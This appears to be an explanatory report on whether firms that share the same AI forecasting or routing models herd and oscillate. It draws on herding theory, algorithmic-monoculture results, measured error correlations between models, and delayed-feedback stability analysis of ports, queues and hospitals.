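# Herding and oscillation when many firms use the same forecasting and routing models

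## What herding and oscillation mean when firms share a model

Companies that move or stock goods depend on forecasts of how much customers will buy, which ports will be clear and which roads are quickest, and many get these forecasts from software built on a small number of AI models. Herding happens when many decision-makers make the same choice at about the same time, whether they copy one another or react alike to the same input. Oscillation happens when a crowd or a stock of goods repeatedly overshoots its balanced level in both directions instead of settling there. The question is whether firms that share a forecasting or routing model herd more than firms that each use their own, and whether that herding turns into oscillation.

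Suppose a storm closes a port. Ten competing shippers who do not talk to each other have cargo bound for it, and each asks the same routing model for the best alternative. Each time, the model uses the same map and the same record of yesterday's queues, and it returns the same second port. Say that port can absorb 3,000 extra containers a day and each shipper has 500. It could handle six of the shippers, but all ten together bring 5,000 containers, and the ships queue. A day or two later the queue appears in the data. Shippers whose cargo is still at sea ask again, the model returns a third port, and they all turn towards it. The second port empties while the third fills up.

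Diversions can crowd ports without AI. *Container Contagion* (LaRocco, 2026) described how cargo displaced by the war with Iran congested Indian ports such as Mundra. A shared model might make the ten shippers' choices more uniform, if they would otherwise have picked several different ports. The argument that it adds enough uniformity to matter has four premises.

1. Shared models correlate decisions. Firms that put similar questions to the same model get similar answers.
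2. Correlated decisions do not average out. When firms err independently, one orders too much while another orders too little. When they all err in the same direction, nothing cancels.
3. The resource is limited, so crowding hurts. A port, a road or a supplier's production line serves everyone worse once too many arrive.
4. Decisions rest on delayed information and ignore what others will do. Each firm reacts to the queue as it stood some time ago, and reacts as though it were the only one doing so.

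Therefore shared models amplify swings.

Firms herd when their choices are correlated and do not cancel out, and herding does harm when capacity is limited. The herd swings back and forth only if firms also act on outdated information and ignore one another. Kaysi (1992), in *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, drew a similar distinction for road traffic. "Concentration" happens when good information makes drivers' views of the roads more alike, so that drivers with similar preferences choose the same routes at the same hours. It can happen even if every driver is perfectly rational. "Overreaction" happens when drivers shift a jam from one road to another, perhaps repeatedly, because neither they nor the information system can forecast how everyone will use the information. On this account, a better forecast of other people's responses could cure overreaction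 without reducing concentration.

Each premise can fail. Firms that share a model may feed it different sales histories and constraints, and so get different answers. The port may have room to spare. The firm that runs the model may take account of the effect of its own advice. The conclusion is also comparative. It concerns the difference between a monoculture, in which all decision-makers use one model, and a polyculture, in which each uses a different one. A swing by itself is no evidence that sharing a model caused it, because swings predate today's AI models. Orders already varied more than sales, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect, and share prices sometimes collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what traders call flash crashes. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that a group can make worse decisions overall by converging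 on one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any member of the group alone.

### Copying, common input and collusion

Firms can end up at the same port because they copy each other. Two papers published in 1992 give the standard explanation of why a sensible person would copy. One of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), describes 100 people choosing in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's hint, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51 percent and goes to A as well. She would have done so whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from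 her choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 eat at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this an informational cascade, which occurs when a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them, regardless of her own information. In the paper's simplest model, people adopt or reject something one after another, each holding a private signal that is right with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half. If the first two people both adopt, the third adopts even when her signal points the other way, and so does everyone after her. Such herds are often wrong. For *p* = 0.55, *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the probability of a mistaken cascade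 as 0.434, hardly better than the 0.45 chance of error for a person who uses only her own signal. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on what the first few people knew, so a small piece of public news can reverse them.

All of this requires people to decide in sequence and to see what their predecessors chose. Ten shippers who query the same model in the same hour do neither. Bikhchandani and Sharma's test for herding is whether a decision-maker would have chosen differently had she not known what others chose. The shippers would not have, because they didn't know what the others chose and shared only an input. Bikhchandani and Sharma called this "spurious herding", in which people who face similar problems with similar information make similar decisions. For example, many investors sell shares after a sudden rise in interest rates, although nobody is following anybody. In 2023 Gary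 Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, connected this to AI when he warned of traders who get "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator".

Spurious herding, in which firms act alike because they share an input, can harm shippers as much as copying one another would. Bikhchandani and Sharma described this kind of herding as efficient, but their survey set aside situations in which one person's action directly changes another's payoff, such as bank runs. A congested port is one of these situations, so their conclusion does not carry over to it.

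The two kinds of herding also call for different remedies. In Banerjee's model, everyone may gain if the first few people cannot see one another's choices, because their choices then reveal their private hints. Hiding the shippers' bookings from one another would not have this benefit, because shippers who have left the judgement to one model may have no private hints to reveal. Showing them the bookings might even help, since a shipper who sees the second port filling up has a reason to go elsewhere. The two kinds can also mix in practice. For example, a routing model that treats heavy bookings as a sign of a good port steers shippers toward the choices others have made. Bikhchandani and Sharma also doubted that data on what people did could always distinguish the two kinds.

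Collusion is also different, because it involves competitors acting together for joint gain. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in the United States whatever its effect or intent. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that firms' predictions can now become correlated without any agreement, when their algorithms have similar training data, benchmarks or pre-trained models. Cases where software learns to collude by itself are harder to classify. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* argues that pricing programs that do this without human intervention do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US prohibition on agreements that restrain trade, and proposes a way to make their conduct unlawful. The shippers' case is easier to classify, because colluding sellers profit from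 matching each other's prices, while each shipper in the queue would be better off if the other nine had gone elsewhere.

### When following the crowd pays and when it costs

People sometimes benefit from making the same choice as everyone else, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road or shippers use containers of the same dimensions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts situations where matching helps with those where it hurts, using two games in which two players each pick one of *n* options. In a coordination game, each player earns 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise. A divergence game reverses these payoffs. The expected payoff in the coordination game is therefore the probability that the picks match, called the agreement rate, and in the divergence game it is one minus the agreement rate.

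Two firms that each pick one of five ports at random will agree one time in five, so they can expect 0.2 in the coordination game and 0.8 in the divergence game. If both firms instead give the same input to the same deterministic algorithm, one that always gives the same output for the same input, they will agree every time. This helps them settle on a standard but prevents them from spreading out, so they earn 1 in the coordination game and 0 in the divergence game.

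That result assumes that the firms run the same algorithm on the same input, with no randomness. If any of these conditions fails, the firms may diverge. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) considers *N* AI agents that draw on a resource with room for *C* of them. If every agent asks for a unit with probability *C*/*N*, they all follow the same rule, but their choices are uncorrelated because each draws its own random number. Their choices become correlated when the agents reason in similar, deterministic ways from the same recent history.

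Mori and Johnson's title refers to the best-known model of a setting where crowding makes people worse off. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) based it on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, knowing only the attendance in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so a person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home. No forecasting method can stay correct if all 100 people adopt it, because their response would make its forecasts wrong: "If all believe few will go, all will go." A forecast that becomes false because people act on it is called self-defeating.

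Arthur gave each simulated bar-goer their own handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the mirror image of last week around 50". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60. At any time, about 40 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60 percent forecast fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone shared the same set of rules.

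Suppose 35 people came last week and all 100 people forecast the same attendance as last week. They expect 35, so all of them go. The next week they expect 100, so nobody goes. The week after that they expect nobody, so all 100 go again. Attendance alternates between full and empty for as long as they keep the rule. Now suppose they all forecast the mirror image of last week's attendance around 50. After an attendance of 35 they expect 65, so everyone stays at home. After an attendance of 0 they expect 100, so everyone stays at home again, and the bar is empty every Thursday while all 100 people expect it to be full. A shared rule can therefore keep attendance stuck at the wrong level as well as make it swing, but the conclusion of the four-premise argument mentions only the swinging.

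The bar example suits this problem because it includes both a limited resource and old information. But it exaggerates the effect of crowding, since a port slows gradually as it fills, with no sudden change at a particular number. The effect of a shared rule depends on the adoption share, the fraction of decision-makers who follow a given model. If ten people in a crowd of 100 share a rule, they can change attendance by at most ten. The limited resource need not be physical space. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies employers who score applicants with a common algorithm and all pursue the same high scorers if they hire naively.

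### One model used separately, and one system that assigns

How the ten shippers use the model that advises them determines whether it can spread them out. A shared model is a forecasting or routing model, or a close derivative of one, that several firms use while deciding separately. Central assignment is one system that allocates routes or capacity to many users and accounts for the effect of its own allocations. Both could use identical software. As a shared model, it runs ten times, and each run finds the best port for one cargo given the queues on record. Under central assignment, it runs once, finds the best split of all ten cargoes, and sends six to the second port and four elsewhere. None of the ten separate runs could have produced that split, because none had any information about the other nine.

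Traffic engineers met this problem long before today's AI models. Kaysi quoted a 1986 warning that guiding most vehicles along the shortest-time path might make traffic oscillate between routes, and that "route distributing guidance" would be needed instead. Kaysi's own design includes a module that predicts congestion from current traffic, expected demand, the guidance going out to drivers and their likely response to it. The guidance must be consistent with that prediction, so a recommended route has to remain a good one after drivers have followed the recommendation. A shared model that firms query one at a time doesn't check whether its recommendations will still be good after the firms have followed them.

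Copies of a model cannot easily make up for this by reasoning better. If ten copies have the same information and nothing distinguishes them, any reason for one to choose the less obvious port is equally a reason for the other nine. Ballestero and colleagues point out that players in this position need either some asymmetry, such as their names, or an element of chance. Training does not necessarily supply either. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, studies agents that share one set of parameters, the numbers a model learns, and adjust them step by step to improve their results. The learning process preserves the symmetry between the agents and forces them into one particular equilibrium, often a worse one than they could have reached.

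Real services fall between the two arrangements. A software company that logs all ten queries could subtract the first shipper's containers from the port's spare capacity before answering the second, and would then be partly assigning capacity. Two rival companies might each do this for their own customers while ignoring the other's, and the two groups could still crowd the same port. Central assignment also works only for users who follow it. Kaysi thought drivers would lose confidence in guidance, and might stop complying, unless the recommended route turned out faster than the alternatives. Similarly, the four shippers sent to the more distant port will comply only as long as they believe the queue at the nearer one would have cost them more.

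## When the errors of many firms stop cancelling out

Suppose 100 retailers buy the same product from one supplier, and each forecasts its own sales before it orders. The supplier has to meet the total, so it cares most about whether the retailers' errors offset one another. If they do, the total can be nearly right even when every retailer forecasts badly.

### The part of the error that never averages out

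Let *N* forecasters each make an error with an average of zero and a variance (average squared size) of *s*². Let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances between forecasters. That makes *N* terms of *s*² and, counting each pair twice, *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing the total error by *N* gives the average error, and divides the variance by *N*²:

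Variance of the average error = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*]

The first term shrinks as more forecasters join, but the second does not depend on *N*. With *r* = 0.2, the average error of a million forecasters still has a fifth of the variance of a single forecaster's error.

Suppose *s*² is 1 and *N* is 100. If the retailers' errors are independent, their average error has a variance of 0.01. If all 100 switch to a shared model that halves the variance of each retailer's error but gives them all the same error, nothing cancels, and the average error has a variance of 0.5, fifty times as much. But the errors of the retailers' separate models may not be independent. If they are correlated at 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.4/100 + 0.6 = 0.604, and the shared model is the better choice. Sharing a model increases the variance of the average error only if the correlation *r* between the separate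 models' errors is below about 0.495.

The formula leaves out bias. If every forecaster tends to guess 5 percent too high, the average will be 5 percent too high no matter how many forecasters there are. The example also assumes that users of one model make identical errors, although retailers with different sales histories would share only some of their errors.

### Why firms adopt the shared model anyway

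Each retailer in the example halves the variance of its own error by switching, while the supplier bears the larger swings in the total. Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theorem shows that firms can have a similar incentive to switch even when they bear the harm themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) restates the theorem for two firms that each hire one candidate, moving in random order. The firms know the candidates' true ranking only imperfectly. Each can rank them with its own private algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a public algorithm that is more accurate than either private one. For any accuracy of the private algorithms, there is some higher accuracy of the public one at which each firm does better to use the public algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms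 used their private ones.

When firms share a ranking, information is lost at the second firm's choice. That firm hires the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice, whereas its own ranking would have given a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan (the same Raghavan) reply that most objections to monoculture are weaker than they look. One common worry is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm scores poorly will be rejected everywhere. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that a runner-up at one firm may top the list of remaining candidates at the next. They take the objection about lost information more seriously, but limit it in three ways.

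- Independent errors are implausible to begin with. Human recruiters share biases, and algorithms train on overlapping data.
- Firms can opt out. The theorem's gap is modest and arises only under particular conditions, and a 2026 result by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos shows that when firms choose freely among ranking tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach.
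- One algorithm can combine many. An ensemble, which pools several models' predictions into one, gives every firm the information that was scattered across the separate models.

A factor of two is a weak guarantee because it allows a loss of half the achievable value, though Hedden and Raghavan add that the loss is usually much smaller. They tested the ensemble by simulating hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm assessed the candidates with random noise of 0.5. Firms made the best hires when they all shared the ensemble, slightly worse ones when they used separate algorithms, and much worse ones when they all shared one ordinary algorithm.

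The variance formula shows how an ensemble affects the 100 retailers, at least if they all forecast the same quantity, such as the market for the product. If each uses the average of the same 100 independent forecasts, its error variance is 0.01 instead of 1. The retailers all make the same error, but it is so small that the supplier is no worse off than with 100 separate models. If the forecasts correlate at 0.6, the error variance is 0.604 for each retailer and for the supplier. An ensemble benefits from variety among its members but can't create it. It may also be expensive, because someone has to collect the data and build the models that the separate firms would have built, and for this reason Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether ensembling is feasible in practice.

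### From candidates to ports and order quantities

Once one firm hires the top candidate, the next must move down the list, so hiring spreads firms across candidates even when they all use the same ranking. Ports don't spread shippers out this way, because ten shippers can book the same port and then all have to wait. The answer about exclusion from jobs is therefore little reason to expect less congestion.

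Firms choose among only a few routes, so correlation shows up in how many of them make the same choice. Suppose each of the ten shippers from the storm example is equally likely to pick the second or the third port, and each port can handle six of them. If they choose independently, one port gets seven or more shippers about 34 percent of the time. If all ten follow the same recommendation, one port is over capacity every time. An ensemble would not prevent this, because all ten shippers would still go to the same port, even if the forecast of which port is quicker were better.

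The argument about opting out applies fairly well to routes. A shipper that takes a different route avoids the queue, just as an employer with its own information finds candidates that others overlooked. The argument applies less well to orders. A retailer whose errors differ from everyone else's makes the supplier's total orders steadier, but it has no reason to accept a less accurate forecast unless the supplier rewards it for that steadiness.

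Fertilizer doses resemble order quantities in that they add up and their collective excess harms other people. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, models *n* farms that each take their dose from one of several prediction models. A farm's error has a part common to every farm that uses the same model and a part specific to the farm. The common part accounts for a share *c* of the variance. If all the models are equally accurate and their common errors are independent, the variance of the average error is *s*²[*cH* + (1 − *c*)/*n*]. *H* is the sum of the squared adoption shares, so it is 1 if every farm uses one model and 0.25 if four models have a quarter of the farms each. When *H* is 1, this is the earlier formula with *c* in place of *r*, which suits firms that run one model on different data.

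Belgaid then asks when it is worth moving some farms away from the most accurate model. Let *v*₁ be the error variance of the best model and *v*₂ that of the runner-up, and let society weigh the squared average error *w* times as heavily as the farms' own squared errors. Moving a few farms to the runner-up makes their own doses worse but dilutes the common error. With many farms, the move lowers the total loss if

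*w* > (*v*₂ − *v*₁)/(2*cv*₁)

If a quarter of the error is common and the runner-up's error variance is 20 percent larger, the threshold is 0.4. Correlation between the two models' common errors raises the threshold. Once their covariance reaches *cv*₁, adding the runner-up no longer reduces the common error, and monoculture is best whatever the weight.

Belgaid took the accuracy of nine types of model from a benchmark of five Moroccan cereal systems, and set *w* at 20 and *c* at 0.25. The thresholds for the five systems ranged from 0.35 to 2.34. Spreading farms across the three best models, while letting the farms' average error variance rise by at most 10 percent, cut the modelled loss by 10.89 to 41.53 percent. When Belgaid set the correlation between the models' common errors to 0.5, the gains fell to between 1.19 and 15.94 percent, and at 0.95 or more no material gain remained. The weight,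 the common share and the correlations are all assumptions, so the percentages are illustrations, but the rapid disappearance of the gain as the models' errors converge carries over to supply chains.

### How much language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the larger leaderboard, where random guessing would give 13 percent. On the smaller one, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

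These agreement rates are not estimates of *r*, and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A third dataset gives a closer estimate. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, and compared the scores with human ratings on a hand-labelled subset. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That is above the break-even point of 0.495 in the retailers' example, but scoring résumés is very different from forecasting sales, and human ratings are subjective.

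Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, erred together more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the company and, where they knew it, the architecture. This makes it harder for a firm to get both accuracy and independence. In their simulated labour market, employers made the best hires when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

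Forecasts of events show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had closed between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers had probably appeared in their training data. By the formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones, though Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3. All three models were also biased towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging does not remove a bias they share.

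Spiro's measure makes the overlap look larger than it is. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answer "about 50 percent" to everything will have almost perfectly correlated errors, although neither is making a mistake that the other could correct. Similarly, in a supply chain, an unforeseeable jump in demand makes every firm's forecast too low, whichever models they use. That part of *r* would exist even if the firms shared no models, so a high correlation between models means little without a comparison to the correlation between other forecasters on the same questions.

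Correlated advice also has to influence people's decisions before it can make their errors correlated. Spiro checked whether the human crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had, with a correlation of 0.20, but they had also moved towards the truth. After Spiro controlled for this, the remaining association was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (a coefficient of 0.023, *p* = 0.36). The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out.

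Spiro also compared the models' and the crowd's biases by subject. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject categories, which suggests that the models had learned biases people already held. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, though with so few categories the change could easily be chance. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead, since the crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best model. When a purchasing department sends the software's figure straight to the supplier, no human judgement dilutes the error.

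### How much forecasting models err together

Time-series foundation models are another kind of system that companies may use to forecast sales from past sales. They are trained on a very large collection of numerical series and can then be applied to a new series without further training. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are examples. Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, measured the correlation between such models' errors, including whether each forecast was too high or too low. They compared versions of TimesFM, Chronos, TiRex and Moirai on weather, electricity load, share prices and commodity prices. In every domain, the average correlation between models was between 0.86 and 0.94.

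If the models were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, replacing one shared model with 100 different ones would reduce the variance of the average error by only about 10 percent. A firm that switches from Chronos to TimesFM adds very little variety.

Das and colleagues also built forecasts by having a language model read dated reports of events alongside the numbers. On weather and electricity, the errors of these forecasts had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.51 with the foundation models' errors, so unforeseeable events can't fully explain why the foundation models' errors correlate so highly with each other in those domains. If half of a group of firms used a foundation model and the other half used equally accurate event-based forecasts, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the variance of the group's average error would be 70 percent of what it would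 be if every firm used the same model. If the group were split between two foundation models with a correlation of 0.9, it would be 95 percent.

Combining the two kinds of forecast, with weights based on past errors, reduced the average error by 21 percent on weather and 13 percent on electricity compared with the best single component. The gain was much smaller on share and commodity prices, where errors correlated at 0.78 to 0.88 across all the forecasters. One reason for these high correlations may be the measure itself. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that such models give almost flat forecasts of hourly share returns. Two flat forecasts have nearly the same error because both miss the whole movement of the price.

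A firm that builds its own model may still make errors similar to those of other firms. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) compares forecasts of intensive-care measurements across five databases. Seven models trained on intensive-care data had errors correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 with each other, about as high as the 0.91 between two foundation models. The correlation between the two groups was lower, at 0.81 to 0.84. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) suggests the same for disease forecasting. It examines 28 models that contributed to a US hub for COVID-19 forecasts. Combining them reduced the error by 34 percent, compared with the 97 percent expected if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

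Classical statistical methods may offer more variety, at least over short horizons. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) compares forecasts of 120 economic series. One step ahead, a Bayesian statistical model and the foundation models mostly did badly on different series. The correlations between their error sizes ranged from 0.07 to 0.52, compared with 0.80 between two of the foundation models, Moirai and Chronos. Six steps ahead, nearly every model did badly on the same series. These figures describe the size of the errors, not their direction, so they do not show whether firms using the models would have over-ordered at the same time.

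Two further studies describe the direction of the shared mistakes. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated artificial series that grew and then levelled off near 200, as sales of a new product might. Forecasting 48 steps ahead, TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 all predicted a fall, to 128, 98 and 146 respectively, while the series stayed flat. Retailers using any of the three would have cut their long-range orders together even though sales were steady. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, also used artificial data. They found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both overestimate persistence, the tendency of a movement to continue, and fail to reproduce some patterns in which a trend repeatedly reverses. Competing firms that use such models might all treat a brief rise in sales as a lasting one.

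The accuracy firms gain in exchange may be much smaller than the halved variance in the retailers' example. On 1,000 real monthly series, Ebrahim and colleagues found no detectable difference between TimesFM-3 and a standard automatic statistical method. TimesFM-3 also had no advantage over simple benchmarks on intermittent demand, where a product sells only now and then. Its strength was avoiding very bad results on short-range forecasts. A firm might reasonably value that, but avoiding those results does not reduce the supplier's exposure to a common error as much as halving the variance would.

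The company that trains a model could try to add variety by giving each customer a separately trained copy. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this helps for models that sort cases into two classes. Other runs on the same data may avoid a mistake that comes from chance in the training process, but every copy can fail together when the mistake comes from a gap in the data. Suppose one record in 1,000 concerns a port closure. A dataset of 1,000 independent records then has a 37 percent chance of containing no closure, in which case no copy trained on it could learn from one. Getting that chance below 1 percent takes about 4,600 records.

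All of these correlations compare different models on the same series. If one model dominates, the quantity that matters is *c*, the common share of the error when two firms run the same model on their own sales histories, and these correlations don't measure it. Belgaid points out that estimating *c* would take repeated observations across regions, seasons or training runs. The number of firms that share a model matters too. Jander and colleagues warn of the "concentration risk" when many applications depend on one foundation model, and they chose Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 partly for their high download counts. But download counts don't show how many firms base their orders on the forecasts, or whether those firms buy from the same suppliers.

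## How delay turns a common response into an oscillation

If many retailers over-order by the same amount, their supplier ends up with too much stock. The stock swings back and forth only if the retailers then correct the mistake and keep correcting after it is gone. They might do this because, under the fourth premise, each firm acts on old information and ignores what the others are doing. A small model shows how strong the response and how old the information must be to cause these swings.

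### When a correction overshoots

Let *x*(*t*) be the gap from balance at step *t*, for example the number of containers in a port's yard above the level at which the port runs smoothly. A negative gap means that the port has room to spare. If nobody reacts, the gap stays as it is. Shippers react by sending fewer containers when they see a surplus and more when they see a shortfall. Together they try to close a fraction *g* of the gap they see, which is the response strength, but they see the gap as it stood *d* steps earlier:

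*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Suppose the gap has been 100 for some time, *g* is 0.75 and *d* is 2. The shippers remove 75 containers, which leaves a gap of 25. They still see 100 for the next two steps, so they remove 75 each time, and the gap falls to −50 and then −125. They then see the surplus of 25 from two steps earlier and hold back more containers, although the port is already far below its balanced level. The gap reaches −144 before the shippers begin to fill it. It then climbs to 184 and falls to −241, with each swing larger than the last.

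To find the value of *g* at which swings stop dying out, suppose a disturbance changes by the same factor λ at every step. Substituting *x*(*t*) = λᵗ into the equation gives λᵈ(1 − λ) = *g*. A complex λ represents a swing, and disturbances die out only if every solution λ has size below 1. A swing that neither grows nor shrinks has λ = cos ω + *i* sin ω, where ω is the angle it advances at each step. The size of 1 − λ is then 2 sin(ω/2), so *g* = 2 sin(ω/2). Because *g* is a positive real number, the angle of λᵈ(1 − λ), which is *d*ω + ω/2 − π/2, must be zero. This gives ω = π/(2*d* + 1), so the limit on *g* is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), or equivalently 2 cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)).

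Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the same limit and credits it to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). The gap returns to zero if and only if *g* lies between 0 and the limit. At the limit, a full swing takes 4*d* + 2 steps, which also follows from the angle.

| Delay *d*, in steps | Limit on *g* | Length of a full swing at the limit, in steps |
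|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 9 | 0.165 | 38 |

Five firms that each close 15 percent of the gap have a combined *g* of 0.75, because each reacts to the whole gap as though it were alone. At *d* = 1 this is below the limit. Starting from 100, the gap goes to 25, −50, −69, −31, 20 and 44, and the swings eventually die out. At *d* = 2 the same *g* is above the limit, and the swings grow. Four such firms would have a *g* of 0.60 and would settle even at this delay. One firm alone would settle even with a delay of nine steps, so a firm that tested its policy in isolation would not detect the problem.

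The delay *d* is measured in decisions, not days. Suppose one firm's software plans once a day on data two days old and closes 15 percent of the gap each time. If the firm switches to planning every hour but keeps the same data and the same 15 percent, *d* rises from 2 to 48, and the limit falls to about 0.03. The firm would then create a growing swing on its own. It could avoid this by closing a smaller share of the gap each hour, or by subtracting the corrections it has already made but can't yet see in the data. However, its records cover only its own corrections, not those of the other four firms.

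The equation also allows swings to grow without limit. Real swings level off because a yard can't hold fewer than zero containers and firms can divert only the cargo they have.

### Old queue lengths in computer systems and hospitals

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they spread jobs over many servers. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers that received jobs at 90 percent of the rate they could handle. A bulletin board listed the queue at every server and was updated at fixed intervals. Sending each job to the shortest queue worked best when the list was always current, but worse than picking a server at random when the list was even slightly out of date. All the jobs that arrived between two updates went to the few servers that had looked idle, and overloaded them while other servers emptied. Mitzenmacher called this "herd behavior" and compared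 it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened supermarket aisle. Engineers had noticed "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" in a real system called TranSend, which updated its load information periodically. They solved the problem by having the system add each new job to the posted queue as soon as it assigned the job.

Mitzenmacher also varied the share of jobs that followed the rule of going to the shortest posted queue, while the rest compared two randomly chosen servers. One unit of time is the average length of a job. With information five units old, when 1 percent of jobs followed the rule, they took 4.67 units on average and the rest took 4.96. When 25 percent followed it, they took 7.16 units and the rest took 5.71. A firm that measured its own results would then have a reason to abandon the rule, so this kind of herding can limit itself. With information one unit old, though, the 25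 percent still did better than the rest, and the average over all jobs was no worse than when none followed the rule.

Outdated load data remains a problem for large computing services. *Balanced allocation* (2026) points out that software distributing requests across servers worldwide cannot have perfect information about every server.

Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, studied customers who choose between two queues after seeing how long each was a fixed time ago. More customers join the queue that looked shorter, but not all of them do. Pender and colleagues treated customers as a continuous flow and found the exact delay at which the balance between the queues breaks down:

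critical delay = 2 arccos(−2μ/λ) / √(λ² − 4μ²)

In this formula, λ is the rate at which customers arrive and 1/μ is the average service time. If ten customers arrive during an average service time, the critical delay is about 0.36 of a service time. If services average an hour, information 22 minutes old would be enough to make the queues swing in opposite directions. A higher arrival rate lowers the critical delay. Pender and colleagues pointed to a Florida hospital whose website, at 4:04 p.m., listed an emergency-room wait measured 20 minutes earlier.

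Many hospitals post the average wait over a past period, such as the last four hours. Pender and colleagues showed that such averages can also cause oscillation. *The impact of delay announcements on hospital network coordination* (2019) found the same for patients who are sensitive to waiting, and gave evidence suggesting that these oscillations occur in US hospital networks. According to Columbia Business School's *Improving Hospital Operations*, this research covered more than 200 hospitals and also found that patients who respond to posted waits can help balance the load when the information is current.

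In *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, Park, Ouyang and colleagues analysed more than 1.3 million visits to Hong Kong's public emergency departments in 2019. They estimated that only 2.5 percent of patients took the posted waits into account, and that these patients would travel 6.8 kilometres further to save an hour. The posted figure covers the previous three hours, but with so few patients using it, the crowd's overall response is weak. In a simulation of three of the hospitals, raising the share to 15.8 percent and shortening the three-hour window to one hour cut the average wait by 1.4 percent and the number of patients who left without treatment by 11.5 percent. Raising the share much further without fresher data could lengthen waits, which Park and colleagues attributed to patients moving back and forth between hospitals.

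### What sharing adds when the total response is the same

None of these examples needs a shared AI model, and neither does the equation, where only the total *g* matters. Five firms that each close 15 percent of the gap produce the same growing swing at *d* = 2 whether they use one model or five. If a cheap model brings in firms that previously ignored the gap, *g* rises, but five equally cheap models would raise it just as much. Whether firms share one model (monoculture) or use different ones (polyculture) therefore seems to make no difference to oscillation.

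The objection holds if every firm has the same delay, responds in proportion to the gap and sees the gap accurately. In practice, firms differ in all of these ways, and sharing a model may remove some of the differences.

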